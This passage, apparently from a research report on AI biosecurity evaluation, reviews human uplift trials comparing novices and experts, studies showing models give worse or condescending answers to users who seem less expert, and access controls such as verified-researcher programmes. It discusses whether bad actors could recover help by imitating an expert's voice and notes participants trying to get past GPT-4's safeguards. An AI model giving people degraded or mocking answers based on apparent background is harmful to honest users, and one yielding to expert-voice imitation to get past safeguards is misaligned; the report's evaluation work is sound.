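In October 2026, SecureBio published a reply to this kind of argument, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. In it, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest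 route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn these skills. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biology competition each year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it alone, because most students have teachers and a degree takes years.

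The trial is better evidence on that point because its participants had no teacher. Olvera says students sometimes try more than 50 times before they get basic liquid handling right. In the trial, beginners without AI took a median of eight attempts to pass the warm-up exercise, and half passed within about three days. More than half of them also grew cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that beginners would struggle with the task because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results fit the estimates by Jia and colleagues well on basic skills.

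The later tasks fit Olvera's argument better. Even after the recount, 17 of the 29 people who had chosen the right pieces and method failed to complete the assembly. Manual skill may not explain every failure, since some of them may have received more bad advice during the bench work or run out of time. But only 41% succeeded with the right plan in a fully equipped laboratory, so a large practical obstacle remains. Few participants produced the virus, which Active Site describes as simpler to make than influenza.

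The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attack would require, and less about what beginners can learn. The trial can't settle this, because it used harmless materials and left out much of what an attacker would have to do. It does suggest that neither bad advice nor hands-on difficulty is enough to explain why participants failed. Bad advice stopped many of them before hands-on skill could matter, and hands-on difficulty probably stopped many of the rest.

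*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also observed beginners doing laboratory work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a task that involved altering and growing harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three with only the internet had succeeded. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

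Experts also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This made the study a poor test of what beginners can do alone and may have hidden some of their difficulty with prompting. The researchers argue that studies like theirs should focus on describing how AI helps, because people and tasks vary too much for formal statistical tests. Description can't establish the size of the uplift, but it did reveal problems that a success rate would not.

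In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A beginner can catch that mistake by looking at the machine, but has no such obvious way to catch a plausible but wrong choice of DNA pieces. The o1 model largely solved the red-button problem, but participants found its answers too detailed, and reading them slowed the work.

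## Whether writing like an expert restores the lost help

Writing like an expert wouldn't improve a beginner's bench skills, but it might get them better advice if the advice was poor because of how they wrote. Changing how one writes is easier than learning biology or equipping a laboratory, and a motivated bad actor has months to work and can compare answers. One person who succeeds could do enormous harm, even if hundreds of others fail and do none. According to this argument, worse answers lower measured uplift but do little to reduce real-world uplift among the people who matter most.

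The argument assumes that a model gives better answers when a user writes like an expert and changes nothing else. If that is false, writing like an expert won't restore any help, but the way participants wrote also can't have lowered the trial's result. Most objections accept the assumption and claim that bad actors won't write like experts, won't manage to keep it up, or won't be able to use the answers they get.

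### When users say they are experts

The premise is less certain than it sounds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) asked six models the same four questions about giving up smoking. Before each question, the user described their age and background in a sentence or two. One user was an office manager with no medical training, and another was a lung specialist who secretly smoked. The researchers counted how many of seven basic kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement, each answer mentioned.

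In five of the six models, self-described experts got fewer facts than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave experts an average of 2.7 facts and novices 4.2. The sixth, GPT-5.5, gave experts slightly more (4.9 compared with 4.7). Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models treated a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knew the basics. A real lung specialist loses little from that omission, but someone who only claims to be one may need the missing facts.

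The count is a rough measure because software only searched the answers for key terms. It doesn't show whether the facts were right or whether experts got more advanced material instead. The researchers doubt that experts got the same information in denser form, because the two Claude models' answers to experts were no longer than their answers to novices, but answers of similar length can still differ in density. The experts and novices also had different jobs and smoking histories, so expertise may not be the only cause. All six models referred novices to a doctor or other authority more often than they referred experts, but only on smoking advice, which is weak evidence of how they handle dangerous requests.

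In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. They put a description of the user before factual questions with a single correct answer. For three Claude models from 2024, they also varied the user's standing in the field and reading level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research.

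| Model | Questions | No description | Specialist | School student | Advanced reader | Beginning reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | GPQA | 31.2 | 37.8 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPQA | 36.9 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA | 54.7 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | PubMedQA | 40.2 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PubMedQA | 45.0 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
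| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PubMedQA | 53.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 51.1 |

The user's standing in the field had no consistent effect. Claude 3 Sonnet did significantly better for the specialist than for the school student on GPQA, but significantly worse on PubMedQA. No other difference between the two in the table was statistically significant.

Reading level mattered more, at least for the two Sonnet models. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 9.8 points lower on PubMedQA for a beginning reader than for an advanced one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.2 points lower on GPQA. In the earlier worked example, where correct advice adds 30 points to the chance of success, a 5.2-point drop in accuracy would reduce uplift by about 1.6 points. Apparent age may explain some of the gap, since the paper's example of a beginning reader is a young student. But the researchers had instructed the models to be objective, which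 probably made the differences smaller.

The relevance of a user's background mattered more than their rank. On PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55.0% of questions correctly for users with a relevant background and 44.1% for users with an unrelated one. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know the answer. This problem is probably rarer in uplift trials, because participants have little reason to mention an unrelated occupation.

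These results differ from those of studies that tell the model itself to act as an expert, which changes the model's role rather than its assumptions about the user. Akpinar and colleagues describe the benefits in that research as inconsistent, but even a clear benefit wouldn't show whether novices get worse answers. The distinction doesn't always hold in practice, since the model mistakenly took on the identity of the person asking in 35 of the 2,000 cases.

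### When only the wording changes

Changing the wording of a question is a more realistic test than adding a description of the user. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, wrote questions about medical treatments in both technical and plain language. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of the relevant clinical trials to answer from.

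Yun and colleagues were mainly interested in leading questions. When models were asked in technical language whether a treatment worked and also whether it didn't, their two answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they answered the same positive question twice. Plain language didn't make the models significantly easier to lead than technical language did.

This is mild evidence that wording matters less when the model is given the facts. But the study measured whether answers agreed, not whether they were correct, and a beginner often wouldn't know which papers to supply. Yun and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 with access to sources did better on medical experts' questions than on the public's. The two groups asked different questions, so we can't tell whether wording or content caused the difference.

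Rewriting whole requests has larger effects. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations in which a user had shown dissatisfaction with an answer. A language model rewrote the request that had led to that answer, having been told to keep the user's intent. When GPT-4o rewrote the request and answered the new version, the new answer beat the original in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the subject. GPT-4o was also the judge, but human judges gave consistent results.

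Much of this improvement probably came from context that the rewriting model added, rather than from voice. The model could see the earlier conversation, and it made assumptions about what the user wanted as well as making the language clearer. GPT-4o's rewrites succeeded more often in conversations of at least five turns (83%) than in shorter ones (78%), where there was less context to use.

The results also depended on which model answered. When Llama 3 8B answered its own rewrites of the requests, the new answers won only 36% of the time, compared with 59% when GPT-4o answered those rewrites. Also, the original answers had already disappointed someone, so a second answer to the unchanged request might often have won too.

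Zhou and colleagues came closer to keeping the content fixed in their tests, and their results suggest that correcting the spelling alone would leave some of the weakness.

In these studies, writing like an expert sometimes improved accuracy by a few points, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes led to a less complete answer. None of the studies used the questions that beginners ask in a laboratory, so the effect on those could be larger or smaller.

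### What an imitator still lacks

The argument here is only that beginners can recover the help they lost because of their voice by writing like experts. Even if a model favours an expert voice, a beginner who adopts one still doesn't know what to ask or which details to include, so the argument doesn't extend to all the help an expert would get.

Suppose two beginners ask the same poor question, one writing like a novice and the other like an expert. If the model gives better answers to people who sound like experts, the second beginner gets a better answer. But both answers may be much worse than the one a specialist would get. In that case, the gap between novices' and experts' results would greatly overstate how much help a novice could recover by writing like an expert.

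A novice who writes like an expert may also reveal their lack of knowledge later in the conversation, when they have to answer the model's questions or react to its advice. The model may then go back to the answers it gives novices.

Models can learn more about a user as a conversation continues. *Clarify User Expertise* tested how consistently GPT-4o judged a user's level from a single question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, its repeated judgements scored 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another. The paper also introduced a system that asks users about their knowledge before answering. With an average of 1.2 such questions, the system's estimates became nearly three times as accurate.

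Most chatbots don't question people in this way, and they may never correct a first impression that someone is an expert. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. The replies assumed more expertise than the user had shown in 57.4% of conversations, and less in only 4.2%. A novice imitating an expert might therefore keep up the impression for a long time. But if models so rarely underestimate people, novices may also be losing little help that writing like an expert could restore.

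Some chatbots also remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* warns that this could lead to worse treatment of already disadvantaged people. An early sign of inexperience could also carry over into later conversations. It is still unknown whether accuracy falls as a model learns that someone is a beginner.

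Another objection is that a beginner may be unable to use expert-level answers. This objection is also about knowledge, since the beginner's writing style has no further effect once the answer arrives. In the earlier invented example, writing like an expert stops helping once the chance of success after correct advice drops from 40% to 34%.

Some evidence suggests that beginners need explanations. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) tested a chatbot that recommended products and added different kinds of information to the technical specifications. Novices found explanations of the specifications more helpful than performance categories alone. The extra information didn't seem to bother experts, so a model could include explanations for everyone. But these results, like the satisfaction ratings in *ExPerT*, are people's opinions of the answers and don't measure how often people fail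 at a task because an answer is too advanced.

Answers that are hard to understand reduce the benefit of writing like an expert, but don't necessarily eliminate it. A person who doesn't understand an answer can ask for a simpler explanation, though this may reveal their inexperience. They lose nothing if the model only simplifies its language. If the model also becomes less accurate, its later answers will be worse, but the person still has the good first answer.

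### Who would change their voice

People who don't know that they are getting worse answers have no reason to write differently. This objection concerns voice, and for now it may be the best of the five. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants estimated how likely GPT-3.5's answers were to be correct. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly telling correct answers from incorrect ones, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic scored 0.600 and the others scored 0.579, which wasn't a reliable difference. Participants rated their own knowledge, so real specialists might do better, but most users probably wouldn't notice an unannounced loss of accuracy.

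Some degradation is easy to notice. In the 2024 biography test, Claude used condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. Someone who gets such a reply has good reason to suspect that the model has misjudged them. Comparing answers is less useful, because a beginner can't tell from two conflicting answers that their own writing was the cause. The objection also depends on people not knowing about an effect that researchers have discussed publicly since 2022, so it may weaken with time.

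Many bad actors may also be too careless to change how they write, which would reduce the average effect. But the average may not reflect the people most likely to succeed.

Suppose that 95% of actors are careless and complete a long project once in 10,000 attempts, while the other 5% are careful and complete it once in 100. These numbers are invented. The share of all successes that comes from careful actors is

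$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.84$$

In this example, an improvement that reached only the careful 5% would matter almost as much as one that reached everybody, so it may not be very reassuring that most people would fail. However, the example assumes that people who choose their words carefully are also much better at the rest of the project. If they are better because of scientific training, many of them already write like experts, and answer degradation never held them back. The argument about imitation applies best to patient, capable people without that training, and nobody knows how many of them want to cause harm.

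### Degradation as a safeguard

If degradation exists, it makes a model less useful to bad actors who write like novices, but it would be unwise to rely on this. AI companies publicly describe refusals and classifiers as safeguards, but none appears to list worse answers for novices as one. So there is no stated target for how much protection it should give, and no published test against people who adapt to it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that developers must always assume that people will find ways around any single safeguard.

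Developers also have good reasons to remove degradation. Yousefi and colleagues tried a short instruction telling models to give every user the same core facts. It raised Claude Sonnet's average from 3.7 facts to 5.1, and it narrowed the gap between novices and experts in three of the five models where experts had received less. (It lowered Grok 4.3's average, so the same fix doesn't suit every model.)

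Akpinar and colleagues found that a similar instruction worked. On one set of factual questions, an irrelevant description of the user changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22%, but by only 0.3% after they told the model to be objective. A company could make a fix like this for fairness and unknowingly increase uplift among novices. A trial run before the fix would then understate how much the same model could help them.

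Giving beginners worse answers mostly affects people who mean no harm. If one in 100,000 beginners who ask about biology meant harm, 99,999 others would get worse answers in order to hinder that person. People who are refused at least know to look elsewhere, but people who get a wrong answer may believe it. Degradation also depends on who seems to be asking rather than on what they ask, so a student with an ordinary question can lose as much as someone with a dangerous one. It protects least against trained attackers, because their training makes them sound like experts.

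### Verified access for researchers

A company that wants to give specialists more help can check who they are instead of leaving the model to guess. BioTIER, the benchmark of biology prompts, reflects this idea, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). SecureBio thinks ordinary biology should be open to everyone and potentially risky work to verified researchers, while a narrow set of the most dangerous topics should stay restricted.

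One of OpenAI's several programmes of this kind, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. Institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers.

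Under the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, customers of the Trusted Access Biology Program guarantee that the information on their application form is accurate. An institution that lies would be breaking a contract, whereas a beginner who writes like an expert in an ordinary chat hasn't signed a statement about their qualifications.

OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that it introduced in April 2026. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported in May that the company would sponsor access for approved outside developers. They can use the model to build early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company's aim is to give defenders an advantage.

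Checking institutions makes pretence much harder, because a working biosafety programme is more difficult to imitate than a specialist's vocabulary. But an approved institution could still employ someone with bad intentions, and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify. Guerra says such schemes need a precise definition of a legitimate user, and cites controlled access to human genome data as a precedent. She also thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme.

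Verification also can't restrict access to models that anyone can download and run. Guerra's team tested several of these and found them comparable in capability to the leading models. If such a model gives novices worse answers, restricting access to other companies' models won't change that.

Honest beginners gain little from programmes for institutions, and most of them need only ordinary biology. How much of it they can get depends on safeguards that companies keep adjusting. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's benign and borderline questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the riskier ones. These figures don't show whether people who sound like beginners get worse answers when the model does answer. Even a verified researcher who writes poor English might get the answers that the model gives to a novice.

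## Comparing uplift for novices and for experts

If novices get less help from a model because of how they write, experts should gain more from the same model. One way to check is a trial that includes both groups, and OpenAI and Meta each published one in 2024. The results of such a trial are hard to interpret, because experts differ from novices in much more than their writing, so a gap in uplift could have several causes. The groups could also show equal uplift even if the model gave the experts much better answers.

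### How experts and novices differ

People trained in a field usually know its vocabulary, have practice in technical writing and have a sense of which facts a question needs. They aren't necessarily fluent in English or skilled with chatbots. In OpenAI's trial, about half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. A single comparison between the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of the experts' greater knowledge from the effect of their having less practice with language models.

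Experts also succeed more often without AI, which can leave less for AI to add. Suppose that wrong advice does no harm, so that a person who receives it succeeds as often as they would with the internet alone ($w = p_0$). The formula from earlier in the report then simplifies to

$$\text{uplift} = q\,(s - p_0)$$

This is the chance of right advice multiplied by the improvement that right advice brings. The novice in the earlier invented example, with $q = 0.60$, $s = 0.40$ and $p_0 = 0.10$, gains 18 points. A trained person might get right advice 75% of the time, succeed 60% of the time after it, and succeed 40% of the time without AI. That person gains only 15 points, despite getting better answers.

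### Floors and ceilings

Whether novices or experts gain more can also depend on the task and the measure. In the table, whose numbers are again invented, novices get correct advice 60% of the time and experts 75% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | Group | Internet only | After right advice | With AI overall | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Novices | 1% | 5% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 2.4 points |
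| Hard | Experts | 20% | 60% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 points |
| Easy | Novices | 50% | 80% | 68% | 1.36 | 18 points |
| Easy | Experts | 90% | 98% | 96% | 1.07 | 6 points |

On the hard task, hardly any novices succeed, with or without AI. Their success rate more than triples with AI, which gives them a higher risk ratio than the experts, but the experts' success rate rises by more than 12 times as many percentage points.

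On the easy task, the experts already succeed 90% of the time without AI, so even a perfect model could add only 10 points. Novices now gain more on both measures. But if we count failures instead of successes, the experts again gain more, because AI cuts their failure rate by 60% (from 10% to 4%) and the novices' by only 36% (from 50% to 32%).

The difference in success rates is usually the more useful figure for estimating danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes.

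### OpenAI's trial with students and biologists

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks about stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

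GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, although OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

Experts' measured uplift was about 2 to 3.5 times that of students, but each cohort had only 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without it. If we assume that scores within each of these groups had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between the two cohorts' uplifts would have a standard error of about 0.6. The gap in accuracy uplift was 0.63, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

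Only the experts also had the research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second check, in which GPT-4 looked for both refusals and technical errors, found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Students also spent noticeable time trying to get past the safeguards.

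Apart from the difference in refusals, the research version tended to write longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example) and include more statistics. The completeness score rewarded necessary details, so a wordier model could have raised it even if the experts had asked the same questions as the students.

OpenAI says it gave the experts the research version partly to make up for their lack of practice with language models. That made sense for finding out how much GPT-4 could help an expert, but the trial can't show how much more an expert gains than a novice from the same model. Prior experience with language models had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

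Some evidence suggests that the experts prompted better. OpenAI read ten responses from each cohort and found that the experts had asked more detailed questions. This doesn't show that sounding like an expert helped them, since a more detailed question also contains more facts.

OpenAI avoids drawing strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts because the students were older and more experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who didn't have it. Like the comparison in which Zhang and colleagues' novices outscored experts who had no AI, this shows how well the less trained group did, not how much AI would have helped the experts.

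### Meta's hacking trial

Meta's trial avoided the problem of different models by giving novices and experts the same one, Llama 3 405B, which was Meta's largest at the time. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had a technical background but no security expertise. Each person had an hour to break into a practice system without a language model, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

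With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each one. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge.

The order of the two sessions makes these results hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so any improvement could have come from an hour's practice, and a beginner can learn more from that practice than an expert. Novices could therefore have improved more than experts even if the model had been useless. Wan and colleagues mention this possibility, along with two problems that would have made the model look worse. Some volunteers had to leave for meetings when the second session ran late, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers.

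The percentages are also relative to each group's performance without the model. If a typical novice had completed one phase without the model and a typical expert three, a 22% gain for the novice and a 6% loss for the expert would each be about a fifth of a phase.

The volunteers' comments fit the idea that the same answers can suit novices but not experts. Novices reported less mental effort and felt they learned faster. One expert complained that the model often slowed the work by "trying to be more helpful than it needed to be".

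In the two 2024 trials, experts apparently gained more than novices in biology, but less in hacking. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and both models are now long out of date. More recent cybersecurity studies haven't settled which group gains more. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with less experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model, but this was a defensive task. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), the main test subject was the researcher, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five hacking challenges with an AI tool. Three quarters of the competitors in the comparison also failed to solve the fifth. This is impressive, but one motivated engineer can't represent novices in general.

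### Human trials in system cards

Developers rarely report trials with people in system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe their safety tests. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic says it uses the internet as the comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined.

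*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports the largest trial, an outside study with nearly 800 participants. The study found a meaningful gain in planning radiological attacks, but the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Gupta and colleagues found a gain only in the radiological domain, possibly in the same study.

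Anthropic's 2026 system cards cover smaller trials, mostly with people who have doctorates. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April), Claude Mythos 5 (June) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) include the following.

| Model | Who used it | AI expert on the team? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 PhD-level biologists | No | 6 with internet only | Significantly better laboratory plans, but none complete |
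| Mythos 5 | 7 PhD chemists | No | 3 with internet only | Moderate uplift |
| Mythos 5 | 5 teams of three, each including a PhD biologist | Yes | None | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5 | 6 PhD biologists | Yes | 3 specialists against 3 generalists, all with AI | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Mythos 5.1 | 5 PhD biologists | Yes | 2 specialists against 3 generalists, all with AI | Specialists slightly ahead |

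Most of these people used versions of the models with refusals removed. Anthropic calls some of the PhD participants "non-experts", apparently because they had no background in weapons. The term could also describe a first-year student, so two trials of "non-expert uplift" may have very different participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a specific description of each trial.

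#### What trained biologists added

The Mythos Preview trial is the clearest test of uplift among trained biologists. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but published virology procedure, and graders looked for 18 kinds of critical error, any of which would make the procedure fail. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5 in earlier groups.

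The newer Opus model may have been less helpful, but with ten people in each group, differences in talent could also explain the result. The groups' conditions also differed, because the Opus 4.5 users could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a participant, using software that gave it extra tools. The plans it produced averaged 4.0 critical errors and scored at or above the middle of the range for people using the same model. A doctorate in biology evidently didn't guarantee that a person would improve on the model's own work. The elicitation gap therefore also affects experts, although five runs are too few to measure its size.

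#### Specialists and generalists

The comparisons between specialists and generalists come closer to isolating the effect of field knowledge. Every biologist, whether a plant disease specialist or a general microbiologist, worked with an expert in using language models, which should have reduced differences in prompting skill. Each pair had to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease.

In the June exercise, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. In the September exercise, the specialists were slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic attributes the specialists' edge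 to their ability to spot technical details, such as a conflict between parts of the plan that the model hadn't mentioned.

In both exercises, specialists and generalists using AI did about equally well. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so we can't measure either group's uplift. It seems likely that the specialists would have been far ahead without AI, which would mean the generalists gained more, but neither exercise tested this.

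Pairing biologists with AI experts also shows what a well-supported user can do, not what a biologist would do alone. This design suits a test of a model's maximum capability. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants in such tests should receive AI training or already know the tools. But without comparable teams that lacked an AI expert, nobody can tell how much of the success was due to prompting skill.

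The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to run larger human trials. Larger trials would help most with the comparisons in the table, where one unusually good team can change the ranking.

### Who gains most

Novices arguably have the most to gain from a model, because nearly everything it can offer is new to them, while a specialist already knows much of it. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently reported that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may have trouble seeing errors outside their own field. This is a serious objection, because people would then judge the model's help least reliably in the fields where they feel it helps most.

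Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They give no data comparing these groups, so this is a hypothesis.

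Anthropic's observations offer some support for this. In the June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 performed well on chemistry tasks at a level "commensurate with the user's scientific expertise". In September, Anthropic fellows with scientific training tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1 and found that they had to draw on their subject knowledge to frame useful questions. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

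These impressions come from small exercises without a matched group of beginners, but they agree with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that a performance gap that depends on expertise may explain why their novices gained little while trained researchers elsewhere had worked successfully with AI.

Both sides can be right about different tasks. In the simplified formula, people with little knowledge have a low $p_0$, which leaves room for AI to help, but they may also have a low $s$ because they can't carry out good advice. When advice is easy to follow, as on many written questions, $s$ is high for everyone and novices can gain the most. When following it takes skill, novices rarely succeed even with AI, and someone with a degree who lacks a few pieces of knowledge may gain far more. Very experienced people gain less than that because they already succeed without help.

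If so, uplift would be largest for people with intermediate training, and the peak would move towards less trained people as models get better at explaining and at catching users' mistakes. A proper test would give novices, partly trained people and experts the same task and the same model, with random assignment within each group. OpenAI's trial comes closest of those described here, but the model changed between cohorts.

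### Expert uplift and the worst outcomes

Even if novices gain most on average, experts may matter more for the most serious harms. The worst attacks would require many difficult steps, and someone with a low chance of success at each step is very unlikely to complete them all. Chan and colleagues argue that states and similarly equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities.

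Another reason to measure uplift for experts is that they may be able to draw out a model's abilities before novices can. A developer that waits for uplift among novices would then learn about the danger late. Past attackers have also included trained people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

Because novices far outnumber experts, AI can add more successes on a single task among novices but still add more completed projects among experts. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempt the hard task in the earlier table. AI adds 24 successes among the novices and 3 among the experts. If a project requires three such tasks in a row, with independent chances of success at each, AI adds about 0.04 completed projects among the novices and 1.2 among the experts, or roughly 30 times as many.

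That reversal depends heavily on the assumption that success at one task is independent of success at the others. If everyone who completed the first task could also complete the other two, the figures would still be 24 and 3, and the novices would matter more. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, as the laboratory trial suggested, so neither the number of novices nor the length of the project is enough on its own to determine which group matters more.

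Evaluators can also easily mistake an expert's ability for uplift. Specialists testing Mythos Preview consistently produced attack scenarios that were largely feasible, while none of ten PhD biologists without a weapons background produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. But Anthropic accepts that experts can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm. A specialist's feasible plan may therefore reflect what the specialist knew, and measuring what the model added would require a comparison with specialists working without it.

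Since trained people already sound like experts, correcting for the worse answers novices get would barely change an estimate of the danger from trained people. It could change the estimate for novices, but not by much on tasks where they can't use good advice.

### How recruitment shapes the result

Researchers can rarely choose freely between novices and experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most laboratory uplift studies will use college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and familiar with AI. A more varied group would show more about how different people work with AI, but would require a much larger sample.

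If students who are fluent in English get better answers because of how they write, a trial that recruits them will overstate uplift for an equally untrained actor with weak English. The same trial could severely understate uplift for a trained actor on a hard task, because the students would lack the knowledge to use the model's answers.

Other ways of recruiting have their own biases. Meta's novices were technical employees of a company that builds language models, and probably had more experience with computers and chatbots than most people new to hacking. Anthropic recruited participants for its Opus 4 trial through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. People who sign up for such work may also know chatbots well, which would help them write prompts but doesn't indicate how much biology they know.

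Security requirements narrow the pool further. For its study of biological threats, OpenAI accepted only American citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and it trained them all in using language models. These precautions were sensible, but they make it unlikely that many participants wrote broken English, so the trial could provide little evidence of how much GPT-4 would have helped someone who did.

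## Study designs and safety thresholds that allow for user skill

Recruiting different people changes which users a trial covers, but it doesn't show what held them back. To find that out, researchers have to change how a question sounds, which facts it contains or how well the user can prompt, and keep everything else the same. The cheapest tests reuse prompts that people have already written. Others need new participants, sometimes thousands.

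### Reusing recorded prompts

In one simple model-alone test, researchers resubmit the first message that each participant sent about a task and have specialists score the model's answer. They also give the model the full question as an expert would write it. If the model answers 90% of the expert's questions correctly but only 60% of the participants' prompts, the participants lost 30 percentage points at the start because of how they asked.

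That gap combines missing facts, badly chosen questions and voice. It also excludes anything people added later in the conversation, as some participants did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

Researchers can isolate the effect of voice by rewriting each prompt in an expert's voice and running both versions through the model. The rewrite has to keep the same question, facts and even mistakes. This is difficult because a language model doing the rewriting may correct an error or replace a vague description with a precise term, and either change adds knowledge. Specialists should therefore compare the two versions and discard any pair whose content differs.

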